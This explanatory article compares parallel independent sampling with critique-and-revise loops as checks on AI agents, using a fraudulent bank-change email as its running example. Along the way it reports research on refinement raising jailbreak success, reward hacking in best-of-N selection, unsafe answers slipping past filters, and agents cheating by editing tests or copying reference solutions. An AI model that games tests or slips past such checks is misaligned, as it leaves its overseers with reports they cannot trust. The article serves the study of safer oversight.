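# Parallel Independent Sampling and Sequential Refinement as Safety Architectures for AI Agents

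## What are the two patterns, and how can they be compared?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools over several steps, such as searching a company's records, running code, sending email or releasing a payment. Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can manipulate them with false or hostile text, so anyone who deploys one needs a way to check its work before its actions take effect. There are two basic designs for doing this. In parallel independent sampling, the same agent attempts the task several times, each time without access to its other attempts, and a fixed rule turns the results into one decision. In sequential refinement, the agent produces one result, and then the same model or another one criticises and rewrites it, usually over several rounds.

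Both designs depend on how a language model generates text. The model reads a context, which is all the text it has been given, including instructions, tool results and its own earlier work. It writes in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable token. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, so repeated runs give the same or nearly the same result and repetition adds little. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range for drawing several answers to one question. In that range, a single different word early on can lead an agent to open a different file and reach a different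 conclusion. A sample is one run of a model on a task, without access to the other runs.

### One decision, two procedures

Suppose a company's accounts department uses an agent to maintain supplier records. An email that appears to come from a long-standing supplier asks the company to send future payments to a new bank account. The request may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks, or it may be fraudulent. The agent can read the email, open the supplier's record, look at past invoices and check company policy, which requires a phone call to a number already on file. It can then approve the change, reject it, or pass the case to a person.

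In the parallel version, five runs start from the same email and the same instructions. Each opens whatever files it selects and reaches its own decision. Suppose three runs approve and two pass the case to a person. Under a majority vote, the company updates the bank details. Under a rule that demands five approvals out of five, the very same runs send the case to a human. The aggregation rule, meaning the procedure that turns several samples into one decision, is therefore a safety choice in its own right. (The five runs should also only investigate and recommend. If each could edit the record, the first hasty run would settle the matter before any vote.)

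In the sequential version, one run writes a draft that recommends approval because the email quotes a correct invoice number. The model then criticizes the draft, perhaps because nobody has phoned the supplier, and rewrites it in response. Two more rounds follow, and the company acts on the last version.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026) define the two patterns formally in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*. In parallel sampling, each solution y depends only on the prompt, and an aggregation operator φ produces the outcome, y* = φ(y₁, …, y_N). In sequential sampling, each new solution depends on the prompt and on earlier solutions, and the last one is normally the outcome. They distinguish sequential chains that read only the most recent solution ("Markov") from those that keep all earlier solutions in the context ("auto-regressive").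 In the bank case, an agent that reads only its latest draft can lose a doubt it raised in round one and deleted in round two, while an agent that reads every draft keeps the doubt along with all its earlier mistakes.

### Where the patterns come from

The parallel pattern entered language-model research as self-consistency. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to reason step by step, drew 40 separate outputs and returned the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with a single answer to 74.4%. The method needs a fixed set of possible answers, such as "approve", "reject" and "pass on". Using it on free-text investigation reports would require a test for whether two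 reports agree.

Several versions of refinement appeared within a few months. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, gave feedback on it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds, with the earlier drafts and feedback still in the prompt. Across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, results improved by about 20 percentage points on average. Much of that gain came from tasks scored by human or GPT-4 preference. Mathematics scores barely changed (GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%) because the feedback missed the errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

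Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, applied a similar idea to agents. An "Actor" attempts the task, an "Evaluator" scores the attempt, and a third component writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which becomes part of the context for the next attempt. On AlfWorld, a collection of household tasks in text form, a GPT-3 agent that kept these reflections in memory completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. The score may come from the environment, from hand-written rules or from the model's own judgement. Its source matters for a safeguard, because only evidence from outside the model can contradict a belief the model holds throughout. Developers still use the design, as in the home agent described in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), which has a Reflexion memory of at most three reflections.

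In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used critique and revision to reduce harm rather than improve quality. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would explain how to break into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then prompted the model to identify what was harmful in its answer and rewrite it. They did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, each time using one of 16 written principles chosen at random. Harmlessness scores from a separate preference model, trained on human comparisons, rose with every revision, while scores for pure helpfulness fell. Anthropic used the rewritten answers as training data, so the result is evidence that revision can make text safer on average, which is weaker than evidence that a live revision loop will catch a particular bad decision.

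Software engineers faced the same choice decades earlier. *Data Diversity* names N-version programming and recovery blocks as the two primary techniques for building software that tolerates faults. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes N-version programming as a method in which separate teams write programs from one specification and a decision algorithm looks for a consensus among the outputs. The teams are not allowed to talk to one another, because even a casual conversation can carry a fault from one program into another. Avizienis traces the idea to 1834, when Dionysius Lardner, in an article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended giving the same calculation to "separate and independent computers".

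Recovery blocks came out of work at Newcastle on "residual design inadequacies", as Randell (1978) calls them in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, rather than just hardware breakdowns. As Melliar-Smith (1983) describes in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a primary program runs and an acceptance test checks its result. If the result fails, the system restores the state from before the attempt and runs an alternate program, repeating this until a result passes or no alternates remain.

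These two techniques are a poor match for sampling and refinement. Five samples from one model are more like five copies of one program than five programs by five teams, and Avizienis warns that copying software copies its faults. Even separately written programs turned out to share some faults. A recovery block retries without revising the failed attempt. Melliar-Smith notes that when the test fails, the system hides all evidence of the failure from the next alternate, which starts from a clean state. A critique-and-revise loop instead shows the model its failed attempt and asks for improvements. Unlike Self-Refine, recovery blocks keep their sequential attempts separate and depend on a test outside the programs being tested.

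### What happens to an error

The five parallel runs are isolated from one another, so neither mistakes nor discoveries spread between them. If one run misreads the supplier's record and concludes that somebody has already made the confirming call, the mistake affects only one vote. But if only one run detects that the sender's address differs by one letter from the supplier's usual one, the other four outvote it under a majority rule.

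In a revision loop, both errors and insights can carry over from one round to the next. A criticism that points out the odd address can overturn the decision at once, while a draft that falsely states that the supplier confirmed by phone can mislead every later round, because each round reads that statement as part of its context. Isolating parallel samples from one another keeps both errors and insights from spreading, so the comparison depends largely on whether containing errors or sharing insights matters more in a given task.

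It also matters whether an error is random or systematic. A random error varies from run to run. For example, one run might skip a line of the policy that the next four read. A systematic error recurs because its cause is something all the runs share, such as the model's training, the instructions or the email itself. Melliar-Smith made the same distinction for aircraft software, between random coding slips and design errors that affect every alternate and the acceptance test. Recovery blocks helped against the coding slips but not the design errors.

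In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) express the distinction for language models as error = bias² + variance. Bias is the part of the error that persists in the model's average behaviour on a question, and variance is the scatter around that average. Averaging E independent samples divides the variance by E but does not change the bias. They confirmed this with OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by averaging the probabilities the model gave to each answer over up to 32 samples. In a hypothetical case where a single run has an error of 0.20, with 0.12 from variance and 0.08 from squared bias, averaging five runs reduces the error to 0.024 + 0.08 = 0.104, and no number of further runs can reduce it below 0.08. Voting follows different formulas from averaging, but it also reduces error only when errors differ between runs.

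*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly justifies voting by the intuition that many lines of reasoning lead to the one right answer, while faulty ones lead to different wrong answers. This is plausible for arithmetic, where a wrong answer could be any number, but less so for the supplier's email. There are only three possible decisions, so wrong runs have few ways to differ, and a skilful forgery pushes all five runs toward the same wrong decision.

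Revision has the same problem, since the critic is usually the same model reading the same email. A loop can remove a systematic error if some round brings in an external check, meaning evidence the model did not produce itself. The phone call is the obvious check here, but five parallel runs could also request it, so the benefit comes from the call rather than from the loop.

Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging over attempts is impractical for agents acting in the world, because they usually cannot reset it between attempts. For example, an agent cannot send a bank transfer five times and keep only the typical one.

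### What "safer" can mean

A safety comparison has to count harmful actions separately, because the overall share of wrong decisions can be badly misleading. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests to change bank details are fraudulent. An agent that approves every request is right 99% of the time but pays every fraudster. Counting only harmful actions, which here are approved frauds, is also misleading, because an agent that rejects every request gets a perfect score while preventing honest suppliers from changing banks. Bai and colleagues make the same point about an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know".

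Attack success rate is the share of hostile or harmful requests that obtain the harmful result. It should be reported separately because an attacker picks the inputs, and a method that handles ordinary cases well may do poorly on inputs designed to defeat it. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy for mathematics and attack success rate for harmful prompts. In its experiments, mainly with Qwen2.5 models, refinement could raise the attack success rate above that of a single unrevised answer, despite using more computation.

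The two patterns also differ in how they support abstention, which means returning no answer or handing the decision to a person. Avizienis describes systems with only two program versions. When the versions disagree, the system cannot tell which one is wrong, but it can shut down safely or start some other recovery process. A split among five runs gives the same kind of warning without any further runs. A revision loop ends in one text, so there are no separate answers to count, although a verdict that flips from round to round is a hint. Abstention is useful only if the agent refers the right cases. An agent that refers 400 of the 1,000 requests has mostly moved the work to a reviewer, who will soon start to skim. The useful measures are how many frauds went through without a referral and how many referrals were unnecessary.

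### Why cost must be equal

Both patterns use more computation than a single answer, and more computation tends to help by itself. If a refinement loop beats a single answer, that alone doesn't show that criticism helps. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) counts seven model calls in three rounds of criticism and revision (one draft, three criticisms and three rewrites), so the fair comparison is a vote among seven independent attempts. Voting alone raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on GSM8K from 70.1% with one sample (about 297 tokens) to 80.9% with 16 samples (about 4,749 tokens).

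The bank example is uneven by this standard, with five runs against seven calls. Two extra runs would equalise the calls but probably not the tokens, since a criticism may be much shorter than an investigation. Gu and colleagues found a related imbalance on coding problems. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could read its earlier solutions, it wrote far less reasoning for the later ones, averaging under 2,000 tokens in some chains of up to eight. A chain of eight solutions can therefore use fewer tokens than eight separate solutions, so a comparison that matches only the number of solutions may favour sampling.

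Mirzaei counts every token the model generates, including criticisms that no user sees. Tokens the model reads also cost money, and refinement uses more of them because each round rereads the previous work, while a fresh sample reads only the question. The gap may be smaller for agents than for mathematics problems, since five parallel runs may each open the same invoices and repeat the same searches.

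The two patterns also differ in waiting time. Parallel runs do not interact, so they can run at the same time, and the decision arrives when the slowest one finishes. Avizienis noted the same delay in systems that wait for the slowest program version. In a sequential loop, each revision has to wait for the criticism it responds to. If every call takes 20 seconds, seven parallel runs take about 20 seconds and a seven-call loop takes 140, even if both generate the same number of tokens. Mirzaei leaves clock time out of the comparison because it depends on hardware and on how much work runs in parallel. Two minutes hardly matter for a change of bank details, but that delay could rule out the loop for an agent that screens card payments while the customer waits at the till.

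## How do several samples become one decision?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet analysed juries that choose between two verdicts. His jury theorem states that if every juror is right more than half the time, and jurors err independently, the chance of a correct majority rises towards certainty as the jury grows. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that self-consistency relies on the same theorem. Its samples must therefore each be right more than half the time and err independently, and language models can break both conditions.

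### Majority voting

Suppose one run makes the wrong decision on a task with probability ε, and runs err independently. A majority of N runs (N odd) is wrong when more than half of them are wrong:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(N, k) εᵏ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs fail. With five runs and a failure rate of 10%, the terms for three, four and five wrong runs add up to 0.86%, so the vote removes more than nine errors in ten. With a failure rate of 60%, the vote is wrong 68% of the time with five runs and 79% with fifteen. Adding runs makes the more common decision more likely to win, so voting raises the error rate on any task that most runs get wrong.

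The ε in the formula is the error rate on one task, which can be much higher than the model's average. A company might measure a 10% failure rate over a year of supplier emails while 60% of runs approve a very convincing forgery. Voting would then improve the yearly average but make such forgeries more likely to succeed. The company couldn't detect this from the votes alone. Sasahara and colleagues show that a split of a given size is equally likely whether each voter is right 60% of the time or 40%.

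Voting succeeds more easily when there are more than two possible answers, because the right answer only has to beat the most popular wrong one. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates two sources of difficulty. "Bewilderment" is the share of runs that scatter over assorted wrong answers. "Deceptiveness" is the share of the remaining runs that give the most popular wrong answer. In a very large ensemble, the most common answer is right if deceptiveness is below 50% and wrong if it is above 50%, regardless of bewilderment. For example, if 40% of runs are right and the rest spread evenly over six wrong answers, a large enough vote succeeds even though a single run fails 60% of the time.

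### How many objections should stop an action?

A majority vote gives the same weight to approving a bad action and blocking a good one. An any-alarm rule stops the action if a single checker objects, so approval must be unanimous. Suppose five independent checkers each catch 70% of bad actions and wrongly flag 2% of good ones. The any-alarm rule then lets through 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of bad actions, since all five checkers have to miss one, and wrongly stops 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% of good actions, since one false flag is enough.

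Applied to 1,000 requests to change bank details, ten of them fraudulent, different thresholds give these expected results:

| Objections needed to stop a request | Frauds let through (of 10) | Honest requests stopped (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| One checker working alone | 3.0 | 20 |
| 1 of 5 (any-alarm) | 0.02 | 95 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 of 5 | 8.3 | almost none |

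The rule in the last row also requires unanimity, but to stop a request rather than to approve one, and it catches less fraud than a single checker. Two of five catches more fraud than the single checker and stops fewer honest requests. Requiring one objection instead of two catches about 0.28 more frauds and stops about 91 more honest requests, so any-alarm is worth it if one fraud costs more than roughly 320 unnecessary phone calls, as it may well for large supplier payments.

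Real classifiers show the same trade-off. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) made three classifiers by giving one model three kinds of input, and used them to identify members of the public speaking at city council meetings. Requiring two classifiers to agree gave the best precision (93.0% of the speakers labelled as public were correctly labelled), while accepting a label from either of two gave the best recall (85.4% of public speakers were found). A majority vote of all three gave the best balance of precision and recall.

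Lower thresholds help most when the checkers are too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Individual judges typically recognised over 96% of valid feedback but under 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid items. A "minority veto", which rejected feedback if at least four judges objected, caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid items. However, the researchers needed human labels to find the best threshold, and more than two thirds of the invalid feedback still got through because too few judges objected to it.

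### Abstaining when the vote is close

A majority vote discards the margin, which is useful evidence. Suppose each adviser is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, and the two verdicts are equally likely to be correct before the vote. A majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)ᵈ). Opposing votes cancel in pairs, so only the lead counts. Sasahara and colleagues consider 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when the vote is 8–6, the same as when two advisers agree.

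One option is to act only when the vote has a clear lead and refer close votes to a person. With five independent runs and a 10% failure rate, a simple majority vote decides every case and is wrong in 0.86% of them. Requiring four matching votes cuts wrong actions to 0.05% of cases and refers 8% to a person. Requiring all five cuts wrong actions to 0.001%, but a person has to review 41% of cases.

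Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues tested such thresholds with fairly old models. They used Llama 3 8B to extract findings from 500 heart-surgery reports. For the severity of a leaking mitral valve, a single answer was right 70% of the time, and voting raised this to 74% at best. Under the strictest thresholds, 93% of the answers that the ensemble did give were right. When Llama 3 70B did arithmetic without written working, voting did not improve accuracy, but stricter thresholds raised the share of correct answers among those given from 61% to 88% on multiplication. Abstention can therefore be useful even where voting does not improve accuracy.

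How much it helps to review close votes depends on which errors occur in them. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) studied panels of models that judged computer code. The panels rejected correct code 33.7% of the time when the vote was close and 7.5% of the time when it was not. They accepted incorrect code 53.6% of the time in close votes, but also 39.1% of the time in the others. A company that reviewed only the close votes would catch many wrong rejections but still let through a lot of bad code that the panel had approved by a clear margin.

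Abstaining unless all samples agree can give false confidence when a task has a 60% failure rate. Five independent runs are all wrong 7.8% of the time and all right 1.0% of the time, so a unanimous decision is wrong in 88% of cases.

### When runs fail together

All the figures worked out so far assume independent errors, but runs of one model also make systematic errors together. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, describe this with a common-shock model. With probability ρ, all the samples share one outcome, which is wrong with probability ε. Otherwise they err independently. The majority then fails with probability

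ρε + (1 − ρ) × (the independent result)

In this model ρ is also the error correlation between any two samples, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. At ε = 10% and ρ = 0.3, a majority vote of five samples fails 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.0086 = 3.6% of the time, about four times the independent figure. A vote of a thousand samples would still fail 3% of the time, which is ρε, the shared-failure floor. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains that jury theorists have long used a similar device, an "opinion leader" who influences the voters.

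Shared errors hurt the other rules more. With the same ρ, five checkers under an any-alarm rule miss 9.2% of bad actions instead of 0.24%, because 30% of the time they act as a single checker. Requiring all five runs to agree also loses most of its value. It refers 29% of cases to a person and still acts wrongly 3% of the time, because it can't distinguish runs that share an error from runs that agree on the right answer.

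A common summary of the damage is the effective number of votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by k, while averaging k votes with correlation ρ divides it only by the smaller number the formula gives. Five votes with ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and however many votes are added at that correlation, they never equal more than 1/ρ = 3.3 independent ones. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) applied the formula to nine models from seven families and got 2.18 effective votes.

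Anchan and Sen prove that ε and ρ bound the floor but do not determine it. They let each task have its own failure rate. A very large vote then fails on the tasks where that rate is above one half, and on half of those where it is exactly one half, so the floor depends on how many such tasks there are. Correlation determines only the variance of the failure rates across tasks, and quite different mixtures of tasks can have the same variance.

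Take two mixtures that both have ε = 10% and ρ = 0.3. In one, 27% of tasks have a failure rate of 37% and the rest never fail. No task is above one half, so enough votes remove every error and the floor is zero. In the other, about 14% of tasks have a failure rate just above 50%, and the rest fail about 3% of the time. The floor there is about 14%, which is worse than a single run. Five votes fail about 7.2% of the time in both mixtures, so a trial with five samples could not tell a company which one it had. The upper limit for this kind of dependence is

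ρε(1 − ε) / (ρε(1 − ε) + (½ − ε)²)

which gives 14.4% here, against 3% under the common-shock model. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies trading signals from three models, runs into the same gap. Pairwise correlations leave open how often all three are right at once, so the analysis has to assume a particular distribution of failure rates before it can predict the majority's accuracy. A safer way to estimate the floor is to run the same tasks many times and count how many of them most runs get wrong.

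### Best-of-N and the scorer's mistakes

Best-of-N draws N samples and returns the one that a scorer rates highest. Unlike a majority vote, it can return a correct answer that only a minority of samples reached, but only if the scorer rates that answer highest. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that drawing more samples can keep raising the chance that a good action appears among them without making it any easier to recognise.

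*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how much a verifier's errors reduce accuracy. A small model answered 512 grade-school mathematics questions 32 times each, and a verifier, which judges answers right or wrong, chose among the answers to each question. Accuracy was 77.2% with a perfect verifier. It fell to 53.1% when the researchers flipped 10% of the verdicts at random, to 28.7% when they flipped 30%, and to 21.1% when they flipped 50%, which is no better than picking an answer at random. A 10% error rate lowers accuracy so much because wrong answers outnumber right ones. If only one of 32 answers is right, a verifier with that error rate accepts it 90% of the time, but also accepts about three of the 31 wrong ones.

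The same arithmetic applies when a model fails a verifier many times before one answer passes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that such an answer is more likely to be a false pass. A sequential loop that retries until a test succeeds has the same weakness.

Repeating the check does not necessarily help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that if most wrong answers pass most calls to a verifier, a majority vote over more calls accepts more wrong answers. *Verification Trap* (2026) found something similar in programming tasks that contained a false premise, where the verifier wrote its own tests. Because the tests were misleading, raising their number from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often selection missed a correct program among 64 candidates on one benchmark, and helped only modestly on another.

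Many systems score samples with a reward model, a model trained to predict how good people would find an answer. Its scores contain errors, so picking the highest-scoring answer favours answers whose quality it overestimates. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. They prove, under standard assumptions, that as the number of samples, N, grows, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The worrying case is a rise followed by a fall, which researchers call over-optimisation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that with an imperfect reward model, best-of-N can get worse once N passes a critical value.

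Accuracy can fall steeply when the number of samples, N, grows too large. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model called OASST. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a set of hard reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Their remedy lowers the score of any answer that looks unlike the model's typical answers, because the reward model is least reliable on those. With this penalty, accuracy at N = 512 was 81.1% on the mathematics and 11.0% on the reasoning problems. These models are small, and with a stronger scorer accuracy would probably peak at a larger N, but a company would need correct answers from a source other than the scorer to find that peak.

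Selecting the highest-scoring sample can still produce unsafe choices when a safety filter runs before the scorer. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study systems that discard samples a filter flags as unsafe and return the highest-scoring one left. In a simulation, 39% of candidates were safe, 1% were unsafe but passed the filter, and the filter rejected the rest. The scorer's errors varied much more on the unsafe 1% than on the safe candidates, so the very highest scores tended to go to unsafe candidates. The share of unsafe selections rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192.

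With real models the effect was smaller, and it depended on the scorer. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 harmful prompts and filtered them with Llama Guard 3. With a reward model called Beaver as the scorer, the share of selected responses that a separate classifier judged unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With another reward model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8% on the same responses. The filter's error rate alone could not have predicted whether more sampling would make the system safer or less safe.

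Some evidence from agents is also reassuring. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tested a model that chose among candidate actions at each step of a task. A judge with access to the task files examined 2,300 successful attempts for cheating, such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution. It found 17 cases, and best-of-N did not significantly increase cheating. This is good evidence against the worry that selection leads agents to cheat on tests, but it doesn't cover honest mistakes that a scorer rates highly.

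### When any single run can do harm

If the runs can edit supplier records themselves, a vote comes too late. With independent runs that each do harm with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five independent runs each act and each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 41%. If the same runs only recommend an action and the majority decides, the chance of a wrong decision is 0.86%. For rare harms, the risk from letting every run act at first grows almost in proportion to the number of runs. A 1% risk per run becomes 4.9% with five runs and 63% with a hundred. Correlation between runs reduces this risk because the failures are concentrated in fewer sets of runs, but it does not reduce the risk of a wrong majority. Under the common-shock model with ρ = 0.3, the 41% falls to 32%.

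The same formula can apply to best-of-N even when no run has access to the records. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which an unsafe answer passes the filter with probability ε and outscores every safe one. The system then returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one appears among the N samples.

A practical design gives the parallel runs copies of the records, or read-only access, and lets a single process act after the vote. A run that can only read the records can still do harm. If it pastes a supplier's bank details into a web search, it has leaked them regardless of what the other four runs decide.

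### Free-form outputs

A vote on free-text reports needs a test for agreement, since two reports are unlikely to match word for word. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues leave fully open-ended requests out of their analysis, but note that other researchers group such answers by meaning. Grouping requires a judge to decide which reports mean the same thing, and that judge can wrongly group two reports that differ only by a "not" that reverses the conclusion.

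Another approach is to have each run fill in a form and then take a majority vote on each field, but this can produce a plan that almost no run proposed. Suppose two runs recommend paying the new account after a phone call, two recommend paying the old account today, and one recommends paying the new account today without a call. "New account" wins 3–2 and "today" wins 3–2, so the combined decision is to pay the new account today without a call. That is the most dangerous of the three plans, and only one run recommended it. A vote on whole plans would have split 2–2–1, and the decision would have gone to a person.

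Judges can instead vote on whether one finished output is acceptable, as in the study of student feedback by Jain and colleagues. This turns free text into a yes-or-no question, but about 9.7% of the judges' verdicts in the study were missing or did not match the item under review. Repairing most of those verdicts reduced majority voting's largest error in estimating how often a model's feedback was valid from 14.8% to 4.8%, but hardly changed the minority veto's error. An aggregation rule for agents must therefore specify how to count a missing vote. For a payment, it is safer to count a crashed run as an objection than to leave it out.

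## How often do separate samples and models make the same mistake?

N-version programming depends on separate teams making different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do. Without talking to one another, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs and found that several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Most of these joint failures came from a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

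The students had not copied from each other. David Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 how programs can fail together anyway, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

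The first term is the overlap expected if programs failed independently, and the second is the extra overlap that comes from some inputs being harder than others. For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, 40% of programs fail on each of those, and no program fails on the rest. A single program fails on 0.4% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0016% of inputs, but they fail together on 0.16%, a hundred times as many.

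In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs written by two different methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

If the same inputs are hard for both methods, the covariance is positive and the programs fail together more often than independence predicts. If A's hard inputs are easy for B, the covariance is negative and they fail together less often. The two formulas also apply to votes among language models. Resampling one model is like using one method twice, so the full variance adds to the chance of a shared failure. Mixing models is like using two methods, which helps to the extent that different inputs are hard for different models.

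### The same experiment with coding agents

In June 2026 Ron and colleagues gave the original missile specification to five coding-agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). The systems ran 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and wrote programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the original entrance test of 200 random cases. Those 48 programs then ran on a million more inputs, and 27 of them never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

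That ratio of 3.7 understates the overlap, because one very bad program failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Within each language the excess was much larger. Python, Rust and Pascal each had 419 joint failures, compared with the 24, 5 and 3 expected if failures were independent.

A single geometric mistake caused most of the overlap. Two of the specification's 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct test uses the smallest circle that covers the points, but many programs used the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three. When three points lie almost on a line, the circumcircle is far larger than the smallest circle that covers them, so these programs wrongly reported that the points didn't fit. The mistake appeared in all three languages and across several agent systems, though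 none of the Codex programs failed on any input. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The entrance test was unlikely to catch the mistake, because a fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has only an 8% chance of showing up in 200 random cases.

Ron and colleagues then tried every possible majority vote of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a triple, which they take as strong evidence that voting among agent-written programs is useful. But one very bad program raised the single-program mean. The other 47 average about 173 failures, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program.

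Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. Of the 17,296 triples, 11,844 never failed, but the remaining 5,452 failed on about 416 inputs each, and the worst on 419. Eighteen programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs each, and 5,406 triples include at least two of them. That is very close to the number of failing triples, which suggests that these 18 programs shared the mistake. If all 18 made the circle mistake, a program picked at random has a 38% chance of having it, and a vote of three still has a 31% chance of being wrong on the affected inputs. A vote of all 48 would probably get those inputs right, because most programs did not make the mistake. A user with only three programs lacks that protection and could see two of them agree on the wrong answer.

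The experiment used one specification and one program per combination of agent, model and language, so it can't show how much one model varies between attempts. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested this on 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-v3.2, wrote five programs for each combination of problem, language and prompting style. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. Average reliability (the chance of passing every remaining test) was then 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five.

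They compared these gains with what the same programs would have gained if their failures had been independent. Overall, the votes achieved 0.43 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.44 with five. The share depended mainly on whether the programs came from different models:

| Programs in the vote | Share of possible gain, three programs | Share of possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
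| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from one prompting style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Asking the same model to "think unconventionally" therefore had very little effect. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary inputs. This is a problem for a safeguard because a single program most needs checking when it handles unusual inputs.

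Test results can make programs look more diverse than they are. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault: they relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its values were laid out. A company that tested these programs on a few cases might see different failures and wrongly conclude that the programs were unlikely to fail together.

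### Repeated samples from one model

Numerical estimates allow a finer measurement of error than pass or fail. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The 529 questions asked for rough estimates of quantities. The researchers measured each answer's error in powers of ten and split it into the model's average error on that question and the sample's deviation from that average.

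On any given question, two samples' deviations from the model's average error were almost uncorrelated (between −0.010 and +0.032, depending on the model), so the samples were independent in that narrow sense. Across questions, however, the errors of two samples from one model correlated at 0.906, because both included the model's average error on each question. Eckhardt and Lee described the same situation for programmers. By the formula for the effective number of votes, thirty samples were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

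Averaging thirty samples reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. The error would have fallen by 74–79% if the samples had erred equally in both directions on each question. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to as much as 1.0 changed a group's error by about 1% at most, so making the samples more random did not correct the model's mistaken estimate of the quantity.

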